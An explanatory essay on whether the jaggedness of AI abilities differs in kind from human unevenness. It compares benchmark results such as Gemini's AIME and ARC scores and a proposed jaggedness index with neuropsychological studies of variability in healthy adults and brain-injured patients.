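# Whether the unevenness of AI abilities differs in kind from human unevenness

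## What is meant by calling an AI system's abilities jagged?

An AI system's abilities are called jagged when they are uneven by the standard of what people find easy or hard. Such a system can do some things that very few people can do, but fails at others that nearly everyone does easily. Hardly anyone who writes about AI denies that current systems are jagged. Writers disagree about whether human abilities are uneven in the same way, or whether the unevenness of AI is of a kind no person has ever shown.

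Two findings from the second half of 2026 illustrate the range. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports running a separate set of checks, which finished without errors. The proof also took considerable human skill. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann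 Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The same account contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

The other finding comes from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). It shows the chatbots Gemini and DeepSeek advising someone who wants a car washed to walk to a car wash 50 metres from home because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Wu and colleagues built 1,145 questions like this. Each asks for a plan or a calculation for something that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A correct answer points out the problem and offers no plan. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve models tested, answered 54.8% of the questions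 correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 45.5% correctly. Eight of the twelve scored below 30%. These look like trivial failures, meaning AI errors on tasks that nearly all adults do correctly without effort, though one has to measure how well adults do on such questions.

The proof and the failures may come from different models. Claude is a family of models, and the tests of Opus 4.7 date from July, four months before the proof. Wu and colleagues also designed their questions to make models fail. When a strong model avoided the trap in a draft question, their procedure rewrote the question to hide the trap better, and it kept the versions that produced failures. The percentages show a weakness, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary user will get such an answer.

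The newest models may also no longer make this sort of error. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick still calls the model jagged but finds that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The problem Mollick found was closer to a lack of taste. The model built an accurate website for a famous poetry course, but the first version was joyless and the model did not notice. Older lists of things AI cannot do have also become outdated. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, used to be a common example of something a child can do and a model cannot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026.

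### Where the idea comes from

People noticed this unevenness long before chatbots. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it is fairly easy to get a computer to play draughts or take an intelligence test at an adult's level, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract reasoning for a very short time, so reasoning feels hard to us even though it isn't especially complicated. Engineers could use this as a rough guide, expecting formal reasoning to be easy to automate and perception and movement to be hard.

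The map stopped working with language models, because their successes and failures both turned up within written language. In a 2023 paper about an experiment with management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues called this a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily and cannot do others that seem about equally difficult. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, explains the image by imagining a line drawn through all the tasks that seem about equally hard to us. The limit of what AI can do would run back and forth across that line.

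"Jagged intelligence" came a year later, from Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits him with coining the term, but its origin is a little less clear. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reconstructs the exchange of July 25, 2024. Karpathy posted the term at 1:50 pm, Mollick pointed to the 2023 paper at 1:53, and at 2:13 Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before.

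The examples in Karpathy's post *Jagged Intelligence* are now out of date. They include models that ranked 9.11 above 9.9, miscounted the letter r in "barrier", and could distinguish thousands of species of dogs and flowers but could not see whether two circles overlap. The definition has lasted better. Karpathy wrote that some things work very well "by human standards" and some fail badly, again "by human standards", and that it is not always obvious in advance which is which. The later argument starts from that repeated phrase.

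### Two positions

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that for humans, one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar skills, but "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI". Mitchell is referring to models that solve a problem in one wording and fail it in another that any reader would consider equivalent. Mitchell then uses this to argue about what such systems understand, which is a separate claim. In 2024 Karpathy described people in much the same way, saying that their knowledge and problem-solving are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

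By the end of the next year, Karpathy's emphasis had shifted. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, reprints a drawing of human and AI intelligence as two spiky shapes, and praises it for showing that human intelligence is "also jagged in its own different way". The review attributes the difference in shape to a difference in training. Evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle. Developers train language models to imitate text, to please the people who rate their answers and, more recently, to earn rewards on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The models' abilities rise sharply on and near those problems.

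Popular sketches of AI progress show human ability as a circle and AI as a blob that slowly covers it. The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew the blob as a star, and then redrew the circle as a star too. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* builds a long argument on his drawing. On this account, human ability looked like a circle only because intelligence was defined as whatever people can do. People are very good at reading faces, handling objects and grasping causes, but very bad at probability, working memory and arithmetic. They would also look jagged by a bat's standards, since they walk into walls in the dark. The short essay *Intelligence Is Jagged* reaches the same conclusion, saying that humans "are certainly jagged too", with different strengths and weaknesses from AI.

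These positions may not conflict. Mitchell's claim is about predicting neighbouring skills from one skill, while Fraser's is about the shape of a set of abilities and would hold even if every person had the same spikes in the same places. Karpathy could consistently believe both. Both sides also offer very little measurement. Mitchell states the human half of the contrast in a sentence, and Karpathy states it in the caption to a drawing of a star with no units along its spikes. Showing that one star is spikier than another would require a common scale for abilities as different as vocabulary and route planning.

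### Putting different abilities on one scale

Psychologists solve this problem by comparing each score with the scores of a reference group, usually a large sample of healthy adults. For every test, they need the group's average and its standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average (it is the square root of the average squared distance). If four people score 40, 40, 60 and 60, the average is 50 and every score is 10 points from it, so the standard deviation is 10.

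A z-score is then the number of standard deviations by which a score lies above or below the average:

z = (score − average) / standard deviation

When scores follow the usual bell curve, about 68% of people have a z-score between −1 and +1, and about 95% between −2 and +2. An ability profile is one person's or one system's set of scores across many different tasks, all on a common scale such as the z-score. The example below uses invented numbers for a person named Ana and an AI model.

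| Test | Adults' average | Standard deviation | Ana's score | Ana's z | Model's score | Model's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 50 | 10 | 60 | +1.0 | 80 | +3.0 |
| Mental arithmetic | 20 | 4 | 18 | −0.5 | 30 | +2.5 |
| Route planning | 12 | 2 | 13 | +0.5 | 6 | −3.0 |

Ana's raw scores of 60 and 18 can't be used to compare vocabulary with arithmetic because the tests have different lengths, but the z-scores can. Ana's best and worst abilities are 1.5 standard deviations apart, while the model's are 6 standard deviations apart.

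Fraser's complaint about the circle is right on this scale, at least for the average. A person who scored the adult average on every test would, by definition, have a z-score of zero on each one, and so a flat profile. If all humans are dreadful at probability, the scale doesn't show it. But Ana's profile is uneven, and the scale can be used to measure how uneven real people's profiles are.

However, this formula works badly for the two findings of 2026. Nearly all adults do well on a trivial task, so the standard deviation is tiny. Suppose adults average 99 out of 100 on a set of very easy questions, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that gets 55 right has a z-score of −44. Part of that score reflects how similar people's results are on easy questions, and a single test of this kind can make a system look extremely uneven. The formula also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody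 had ever proved. Every member of any reference group scores zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined.

### Four ways of differing in kind

Any two ability profiles will differ somehow, but AI unevenness would differ in kind from human unevenness only if it were distinct in at least one of four respects.

Spread is the range from an individual's best scores to their worst. Some people, for example, are excellent at crosswords but get lost in a familiar town. Comparing spread means checking whether an AI system's abilities lie further apart than a person's can. Taken alone, spread is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a wider gap may be only a difference in degree. It starts to suggest a difference in kind when it exceeds every human case, including the rare ones.

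The pattern of unevenness is which abilities are high and which are low. Many drivers are fine on the motorway but poor at parking. A driver who could reverse a lorry into a narrow alley at the first attempt but could not keep a small car in its lane on an empty road would show a new pattern, even if the gap between the two skills were of ordinary size. One well-documented person with this combination would show that it is humanly possible.

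Structure is the set of correlations between abilities across many individuals, so it can't be seen in a single individual. A teacher who knows that a pupil reads well can reasonably guess that the pupil is also good at arithmetic, because in most classes the two go together. The structure would be different in a school where reading marks didn't predict arithmetic marks, and this could be true even if no single pupil there had an odd report card. Mitchell's remark about one skill predicting another is at least partly a claim about structure.

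Grain describes how close failures lie to successes. A shop assistant might give correct change all morning but get the same sum wrong whenever a customer mentions the weather, and an average over the day's work would not reveal that fault. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar fault in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given the car-wash question and a short set of instructions for reasoning in steps, the model answered correctly in 100 out of 100 trials. When the same instructions were placed inside a long prompt of the kind that companies use in their products, it was right in 0 out of 20 trials, and with another long prompt it was right in 6 out of 20. An ability profile would have one entry for this skill, and whether that entry was high or low would depend on the prompt used in the test.

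### Members of a group and averages of groups

Much confusion in this debate comes from mixing up how the members of one group vary with how the averages of two groups differ. If we timed every member of a running club and a swimming club over a kilometre on land and a kilometre in water, the fitter members of each club would tend to be faster at both, so the two times would be correlated within each club. But the club with the faster average on land would have the slower average in water. Both results would be correct, but we couldn't substitute one for the other.

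Models as a group are far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them on questions about car washes, but this is a difference between averages. It doesn't show whether the models that are better at one are also better at the other. The study by Wu and colleagues found both kinds of result. All twelve models often fell for the traps, but their resistance to the traps closely tracked their general reasoning ability. Twelve models are a small sample, and the questions were far from typical, but this is the opposite of what one would expect if AI abilities were unrelated.

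People who think humans are just as jagged can make the same mistake. Some chess players cannot cook, which shows that people vary around the human average, but not whether a typical model's profile of abilities falls within that range of variation or far outside it.

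## How uneven is a healthy person, and is an AI system more uneven on the same scale?

Healthy people are quite uneven. Most of the evidence comes from neuropsychologists, who test mental abilities to assess brain function and have to distinguish the effects of illness or injury from normal variation in healthy people. A single examination can produce as many as 30 scores. In an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the neuropsychologist Victor Del Bene says that in healthy people "there is always some variability".

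The simplest measure of unevenness is the maximum discrepancy, the gap between a person's highest and lowest z-scores in a set of tests. In *Examining the Range of Normal Intraindividual Variability in Neuropsychological Test Performance* (2003), David Schretlen and colleagues calculated it for 197 adults, using 32 scores from 15 tests. The gaps ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations. The imaginary AI model in the table above had a gap of 6 between vocabulary and route planning, which looked extreme next to Ana's 1.5. At least one volunteer had a wider gap than the model, although that gap was between the highest and lowest of 32 scores.

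Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, used fewer tests and more people. They analysed the scores of 444 German adults aged 18 to 99, none with a known cardiovascular, neurological or psychiatric condition. The six tests covered executive functions, the abilities used to plan and control behaviour. For example, people had to put five errands with time limits into a workable order, trace a way through seven mazes, and think of words beginning with a given letter for two minutes. After adjustment for age, the gap between a person's best and worst scores ranged from 0.47 to 5.20 standard deviations. Only 4% of people had a gap of 1 or less, while 15% had a gap of more than 3.

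The people with the widest gaps had different strengths and weaknesses. Among the 65 whose gap was above 3, the highest or lowest score came from the mazes 29 times, the letter task 28 times and the errands 20 times. This weakens the argument that everyone is uneven in the same places. People may well share some weaknesses, such as poor judgement of probabilities, but they also have individual strengths and weaknesses.

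Very able people are uneven too. Heyanka, Holster and Golden (2013), in *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability in healthy individuals with high average intelligence*, tested 46 well-educated adults and found that everyone's scores varied by at least 1 standard deviation. Their scores generally ranged from about 2 standard deviations below their own IQ to 1.5 above it.

Wide gaps were the norm in a much larger study, *Implications of Psychometric Measurement for Neuropsychological Interpretation* (Donnell, Belanger and Vanderploeg, 2011), which had 21 scores for each of 4,371 adults living independently. About 67% of them had a gap of 3 standard deviations or more, compared with 15% in the German study. The difference is probably due to the German study using only six scores, rather than to American and German adults differing that much.

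### Why more tests produce a wider gap

The gap between a person's best and worst scores usually widens as they take more tests, because each test is another chance to do unusually well or badly. In the same way, the tallest and shortest of 32 strangers will usually differ by more than the tallest and shortest of six. Before comparing two gaps, we need to know how wide a gap to expect from a given number of tests.

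This depends on how closely the tests correlate. Suppose that many people take two tests and that we put both on the z-score scale. The scores on each test then have a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). If the correlation between the tests is r, the difference between a person's two scores has this variance:

variance of the difference = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

If two tests correlate perfectly (r = 1), everyone has the same z-score on both, so the variance of the difference between the two z-scores is 0. If the tests are uncorrelated (r = 0), the variance is 2, and a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other. Scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively, so real tests fall between these two cases.

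The same reasoning works for any number of tests. The variance of a set of scores is half the average squared difference between pairs of them (counting each pair once, and using the usual formula for a sample). Half of 2(1 − r) is 1 − r. So if the scores of many people have an average correlation of r, the typical standard deviation of one person's scores around that person's own average is:

expected dispersion = √(1 − average correlation)

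Buczylowska and Petermann's six tests form 15 pairs, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.42 and an average of 0.25. The formula gives a standard deviation of √0.75, or about 0.87, for a typical person's scores across different tests. Different people's scores on a single test have a standard deviation of 1 by definition, so a typical person's scores vary almost as much across tests as different people's scores vary on the same test.

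Getting from this figure to the maximum discrepancy takes one more step. If we draw six numbers at random from a bell curve, the highest and the lowest lie about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average. For 32 numbers the average is about 4.1. Multiplying by 0.87 gives the gap we should expect in a typical healthy person:

| Number of tests | Average gap, in multiples of the dispersion | Expected gap if the average correlation is 0.25 |
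|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.19 |
| 21 | 3.78 | 3.27 |
| 32 | 4.14 | 3.58 |

The predictions come close to the observed figures. For six tests, the formula predicts an average gap of 2.19. In the German sample, the average was 2.19 among people aged 18 to 39, about 2.0 to 2.1 in the two middle age groups and 1.80 among those over 75. The formula overestimates the gap for the oldest people, whose scores on some pairs of tests also correlated more strongly than younger people's. For 21 tests, it predicts that about 65% of people will have a gap above 3, and Donnell and colleagues found about 67%. This close match is partly luck, because the correlation of 0.25 comes from a different set of tests.

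These predictions also assume that one person's scores roughly follow a bell curve. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* (2023) tested this in 327 healthy adults with 30 scores each. Nobody's scores were abnormally lopsided, and fewer than 5% had clearly more extreme scores than a bell curve would produce. So the assumption seems reasonable for ordinary people, though the study tells us less about very unusual people.

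So a gap means little unless we know how many tests it came from. A gap of 3 is unusual on six tests, ordinary on 21, and slightly below average on 32. An AI model tested on 40 benchmarks will have some very high and very low scores even if it is no more uneven than a person.

### Measuring the whole profile

The maximum discrepancy uses only two of a person's scores. Many researchers prefer the standard deviation of all the scores, which the formula predicts directly and which depends much less on the number of tests.

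Tanner-Eggen, Balzer and colleagues (2015), in *The Neuropsychological Assessment of Cognitive Deficits Considering Measures of Performance Variability*, calculated it for 569 healthy Swiss adults aged 16 to 65, using 20 scores from 13 tests of memory, attention, executive functions and spatial ability. The results ranged from 0.40 to 1.275, with about half the people below 0.76 and only 6.2% above 1. Halliday, Stawski and colleagues (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests*, found a similar average of 0.79 for 30 healthy people over 65, though they had picked these people partly for having no low scores on a separate set of tests.

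Both figures are a little below 0.87. By the same formula, a dispersion of 0.76 implies an average correlation of about 0.4. This makes sense for the Swiss tests, because several of the 20 scores come from the same task. For example, one score measures learning a list of words and another measures recalling the same list later.

Tanner-Eggen and colleagues describe the dispersion they found as "relatively small", whereas Buczylowska and Petermann call theirs considerable, but their numbers hardly conflict. For 20 scores, a dispersion of 0.76 goes with a gap of about 2.8 between best and worst, so a writer can describe the same person as fairly consistent or very uneven by choosing a different statistic. I expect writers on both sides of the AI debate to be tempted to choose the one that suits their argument.

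Counting low scores is a worse measure of unevenness than dispersion. In the Swiss study, 73% of people had at least one score in the bottom 16% for that test, but 97% would have if the 20 scores had been unrelated. The count also reflects general ability, since a person can be weak at many things without being uneven. Of the people with less than 12 years of education, 72.6% had at least three scores that low, against 37.7% of the others, yet the two groups did not differ in dispersion.

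Researchers disagree about whether people become more uneven with age. Tanner-Eggen and colleagues found that they do, while Buczylowska and Petermann found the least unevenness among the oldest. *Heterogeneous Ability Profiles May Be a Unique Indicator of Impending Cognitive Decline* (Salthouse and Soubelet, 2014) found almost no relation between age and unevenness in 4,775 adults. General ability is only weakly correlated with unevenness (0.10 in the German study and −0.13 in the Swiss one). It therefore makes little difference which healthy adults we compare with AI.

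Some of the unevenness in a person's test scores does not reflect uneven abilities. People make lucky guesses and lose concentration, and one memory test may suit someone better than another test does. Salthouse and Soubelet reduced these effects by averaging three tests for each of four abilities: memory, speed, reasoning and spatial visualisation. They still found large differences between people. Two adults in their forties had almost the same overall average, but one had a dispersion of 0.21 and the other 0.94.

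Among people over 65 whose abilities changed at a typical rate over the next few years, the average dispersion was 0.48, well below the figures from single tests. Chance explains part of the difference. Broad averages also correlate more strongly with each other than single tests do, which would lower the dispersion even if every test were perfectly accurate. An AI model's benchmark score often comes from hundreds of questions or many attempts, so it contains less chance variation than a person's score from one morning of testing. To that extent, the human figures above overstate how uneven people are compared with AI models.

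### The jaggedness index

In January 2026, a group at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this kind for AI models in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The measure first converts a model's score on each task into a z-score against a human reference group, then caps extreme values at a limit, C. In the paper's example C is 3, so a z-score of 8 becomes 3, and the −44 from a question like the car-wash one becomes −3.

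The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these limited z-scores across N tasks:

J = √( sum of (z − average z)² / N )

The index measures unevenness, regardless of the level of ability. It is 0 if the model is the same distance above or below people on every task, and it cannot be higher than C. A model that was equally bad at everything would therefore score 0, as would one that was equally good at everything.

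The jaggedness index is almost the same calculation that neuropsychologists use for patients and volunteers. *Imaging the aging brain*, which describes a study of ageing with 142 people and 14 test scores, gives the usual version. Unlike the index, it doesn't limit extreme values, and it divides by N − 1 instead of N, where N is the number of tests. Dividing by N − 1 makes the result about 4% larger with 14 scores and 41% larger with two.

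Morris and colleagues illustrate the index by comparing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, on two tasks. One is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for school students who have done well in an earlier round. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid.

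| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | 13.20 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score | +1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro's score | 14.25 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro's z-score | +2.29 | +0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average, and its puzzle score is 1.02 below. These two z-scores average about 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so the index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average z-score is 1.38 and the index is 0.91. With two tasks, the index is always half the gap between the z-scores, which is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro.

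The newer model was better at both tasks and less uneven, because it improved more on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to show how the method works. They leave measuring real models' jaggedness to later research, and they don't say how an individual person would score on the index.

### How unusual would these gaps be in a person?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's index of 1.50 doesn't show that it is more uneven than the 569 people in the Swiss results, even though none of them had a dispersion above 1.275. The model's index comes from two scores and theirs come from 20, and a standard deviation from two scores varies far more. If the Swiss figures had come from only two tests with a correlation of 0.25, about one person in seven would have been above 1.275 by chance.

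A fairer question is how many people would show a gap between two tests as wide as the model's. Neither Morris and colleagues nor the psychologists answer this, so the rough estimate below is new. It assumes that the same group of people took both AIME and ARC-AGI-1, and it uses the correlation of 0.25 from the German study.

The difference between two such tests has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5, so its standard deviation is √1.5, or about 1.22. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap of 3.01 is about 2.46 standard deviations from zero. In a bell curve, about 1 person in 70 (1.4%) would have a gap at least this wide in either direction. Gemini 3 Pro's gap of 1.82 is 1.49 standard deviations from zero, and about 1 person in 7 would have a gap at least as wide.

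In a town of 10,000 adults, roughly 140 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro on two tests like these. Half would be better at the maths and half at the puzzles, so about 70 would be stronger on the same test as the model. That is unusual, but any large employer probably has a few such people. A gap the size of Gemini 3 Pro's would be unremarkable in a person.

The borrowed correlation makes a fair amount of difference:

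| Correlation between the two tests | People with a gap of at least 3.01 | People with a gap of at least 1.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 15 |

A correlation of 0.5 between contest maths and visual puzzles would not be surprising in the general population. It could easily be lower among people who have qualified for a maths contest, since they differ less from each other in ability. In all three cases, many healthy people would have such gaps.

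### Reasons to distrust the estimate

The human norms are a bigger problem than the correlation. The maths norm comes from people who had qualified for the contest, and Morris and colleagues label it an expert norm. The puzzle norm comes from a separate sample of people who had not qualified for any such contest. The z-scores of 1.99 and −1.02 are therefore relative to different groups and can't be read as positions in a single population.

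Most adults would get very few AIME questions right. Suppose adults would average 1 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 2 (both numbers are invented). Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths z-score would then be 6.1. The limit reduces it to 3, so the gap becomes 4.02, and about 1 person in 1,000 would have a gap that large. Without the limit, the gap is 7.12, and the same method gives fewer than 1 person in 100 million.

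The last figure is absurd as a count of people. Morris and colleagues estimate that a score of 13.2 is in about the top 3% of their expert group, so a fair number of teenagers do that well each year, and some of them are presumably poor at visual puzzles. The method fails because scores on a contest this hard would not follow a bell curve among ordinary adults, since nearly everyone would score close to zero and a few people would score far higher. Still, the same two test results have now produced estimates of 1 in 70, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million. The choice of norm and limit affects the answer more than the difference between the two Gemini models does.

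Another problem is that the limit is meant to prevent extreme results, which are what people have in mind when they say that no human was ever this uneven. With a limit of 3, a model slightly better than the best thousandth of people at mathematics gets the same z-score as one that proves theorems nobody had managed to prove.

Neither model in the Gemini example reaches the limit, but the contest has its own ceiling. A perfect 15 is a z-score of only 2.50, and a perfect score on the puzzles is 1.57. A model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47 and look fairly smooth, however far its real abilities in the two areas exceeded ours. These ceilings also explain some of the improvement between the two models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained at most about half a standard deviation in maths but more than two and a half on the puzzles.

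Morris and colleagues call these two tasks "particularly instructive" because the older model's results on them go in opposite directions. That is a sensible way to choose an illustration, but it isn't random selection. If someone looked through 21 benchmarks and reported the model's best and worst results, the human comparison would be a person's best and worst results on 21 tests. About two thirds of the adults studied by Donnell and colleagues had a gap of at least 3 between those results, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would be typical. But nothing suggests that these are the model's two most extreme results, and a wider search might find a much larger gap.

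Finally, neither task is trivial. The average person in the reference group failed more than a third of the ARC puzzles. The human figures come from tests that spread healthy people out, because a test that everyone passes can't show a clinician how healthy people differ. Dispersion scores therefore don't include questions as easy as whether to take the car to the car wash.

Adding such questions would make the models, and some people, look far more uneven. When nearly everyone scores 99 out of 100, a tired volunteer who scores 90 has a z-score of −9. Donnell and colleagues warn about this problem in clinical work. Scores on many common tests bunch near the top with a tail of lower ones, and treating them as a bell curve makes healthy people seem impaired. Extreme z-scores on trivial tasks are therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that a model's spread is beyond the human range.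 A fair test would need to measure how often healthy adults fall that far below the rest on something easy.

On the two tasks for which we have data, the older Gemini model was as uneven as an unusual but healthy person, and the newer model was as uneven as an ordinary person. Showing that AI unevenness differs in kind would require either results from a much wider set of tasks or evidence about something other than spread.

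### The choice of yardstick

One objection to the whole procedure is that the index measures distance from the human average, so the average human scores 0 by definition, whatever weaknesses people share. Morris and colleagues accept this. They note that even average human performance has peaks and valleys, but they count a model with the same ones as smooth.

We could just as well use the average AI model as the reference. The numbers in the table below are again invented. The standard deviations (in brackets) measure how much adults, or models, differ from one another.

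| Task | Average adult | Average model | The model's z, against adults | The adult's z, against models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 40 (20) | 80 (20) | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Visual puzzles | 60 (20) | 50 (10) | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Everyday plans | 90 (10) | 70 (10) | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.65 | 1.70 |

The same abilities can look even or uneven depending on which group is the baseline. Measured against adults, the average adult is perfectly even and the average model has an index of 1.65. If models are the baseline instead, the average model is perfectly even and the average adult has an index of 1.70. By that standard, people are unusual because they can plan a trip to the car wash but remember little of what is in an encyclopedia.

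The comparison with real people in the previous sections partly avoids this problem, because it compares a model with individuals, who are also uneven on the human scale. But it still isn't like for like. A person's profile on that scale reflects only how that person differs from other people. A model's profile reflects both how it differs from other models and how models in general differ from people. If we scored people against models, people's profiles would include that extra difference instead. A model could therefore have a wide spread on the human scale because AI systems as a group are good at different things from people, even if no model was unusual compared with other models.

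A neutral scale would settle whether AI systems are more uneven than healthy people, but it is hard to think of one. The percentage of correct answers isn't neutral, because it depends on which questions somebody chose, usually with human test-takers in mind. Easier questions on a maths test would raise everyone's score and change the apparent gap between maths and other abilities.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that AI is jagged and people are smooth, if that claim is meant to describe the two sets of abilities alone. It weakens the practical uses of the index much less. Morris and colleagues chose a human baseline because many of their safety and usability concerns involve differences between what people and models can do. When a new colleague drafts a difficult contract well, a manager can reasonably assume that the same person can read a calendar. The manager learned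 to make that assumption from people, so a human baseline is the right one for estimating how badly the assumption will fail with a model.

The claim that no human mind has ever been this uneven should also be judged by how much people differ from each other, because it is about whether a person could have a particular profile. Testing it properly would require comparing the models with the most uneven people known, but the studies of healthy adults deliberately left those people out.

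## How far apart can abilities come in brain injury, developmental conditions and savants?

The most striking gaps between human abilities appear in people whom the studies of healthy adults left out. In January 1980, a herpes infection of the brain damaged both temporal lobes of J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics student. By August his IQ was average, at 101 on the verbal part of a standard test and 103 on the rest. But he could identify only 6% of the animals and plants in a set of pictures, compared with 90% of the objects. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) describes him and three other people recovering from the same illness. When asked to define words, he said a briefcase was a "small case used by students to carry papers", but he didn't know what a parrot was. Nearly every adult knows that, so a chatbot that couldn't answer would be seen as failing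 a trivial question.

Another of the four, a 48-year-old naval engineer called S.B.Y., had lost easy words and kept harder ones. He could define 94% of less common abstract words but only 50% of less common concrete words. He said malice was "To show bad will against somebody", but that a frog was an animal that was "not trained" and ink was something to put on food. *A selective deficit in imageable concepts* lists four other patients who did better with abstract words than with concrete ones, though the opposite is more common. People often describe AI as good at what is hard and bad at what is easy, and S.B.Y. fits that description too, at least for words.

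### When does a gap count as abnormal?

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is impaired while another is spared. A single dissociation is hard to interpret because one task may be harder than the other. For example, many four-legged animals look alike, and most people are less familiar with animals than with everyday objects, so mild damage to general knowledge might affect animals first. Warrington and Shallice tested whether familiarity explained the difference by showing patient S.B.Y. drawings with published familiarity ratings. After they allowed for familiarity, he still did much better with objects (60%) than with animals (13%) or foods (25%).

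A double dissociation, in which a second case shows the reverse pattern, is better evidence. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes two stroke patients who did better with living things than with objects. Both patterns could not occur if one category were always harder than the other.

Clinicians also have to decide how big a gap between two scores must be to count as a dissociation. They used to call a patient dissociated if one score was in the impaired range and the other was normal. Suppose the cut-off is a z-score of −1.64, which marks the lowest 5% of healthy people. A patient with −1.7 on one test and −1.5 on another would then have a dissociation, even though the scores are almost the same. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.25, about 87% of healthy people have a gap at least that wide. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single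 case* (2005) reports simulations in which patients with two equally impaired abilities very often met the old criteria for a dissociation.

The psychologist John Crawford and the statistician Paul Garthwaite proposed a stricter criterion, which requires two things:

- The patient's score on one task must be abnormally low.
- The gap between the two tasks must also be abnormal, compared with the same gap in healthy people.

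A simplified version of the test for the gap is:

t = (z on task X − z on task Y) / √( 2(1 − r) × (n + 1)/n )

Here r is the correlation between the tasks and n is the number of healthy people in the comparison group. The factor 2(1 − r) is the variance of the difference between two scores, as in the previous section. The other factor means a larger gap is needed when n is small, because a few people give only a rough idea of what is normal. (The full version also allows for error in the standard deviations.) With a correlation of 0.25 and thousands of healthy people, a gap must be at least 2.4 standard deviations to count as unusual, meaning that fewer than 1 in 20 healthy people would show one that large. With ten healthy people, it must be at least 2.9.

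Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap of 3.01 between contest maths and visual puzzles, reported in the previous section, meets the second requirement if we accept those norms. But its puzzle score was only 1.02 standard deviations below average, and about 15% of people would do worse, so a neuropsychologist who saw these two scores in a patient would not diagnose a dissociation.

### The gaps in standard deviations

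J.B.R.'s ordinary test results give almost no sign of his problem. The IQ test had seven parts, each scaled to an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. In August 1980 his best score was 15, for arithmetic, and his lowest was 7, for repeating digits and for putting pictures in order. The gap is 2.7 standard deviations, compared with the roughly 2.3 that the method in the previous section predicts for a healthy person taking seven tests.

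So a man who did not know what a parrot was would have looked only slightly more uneven than average. Measures of dispersion detect a gap in someone's knowledge only if one of the tests covers it, and a jaggedness index based on standard AI benchmarks could miss a similar gap in a model. Converting the parrot question into a z-score wouldn't fix this, because healthy adults hardly vary on it. Warrington and Shallice also had no standard deviation to use, because they compared J.B.R. with a single healthy person, on a list of 312 words.

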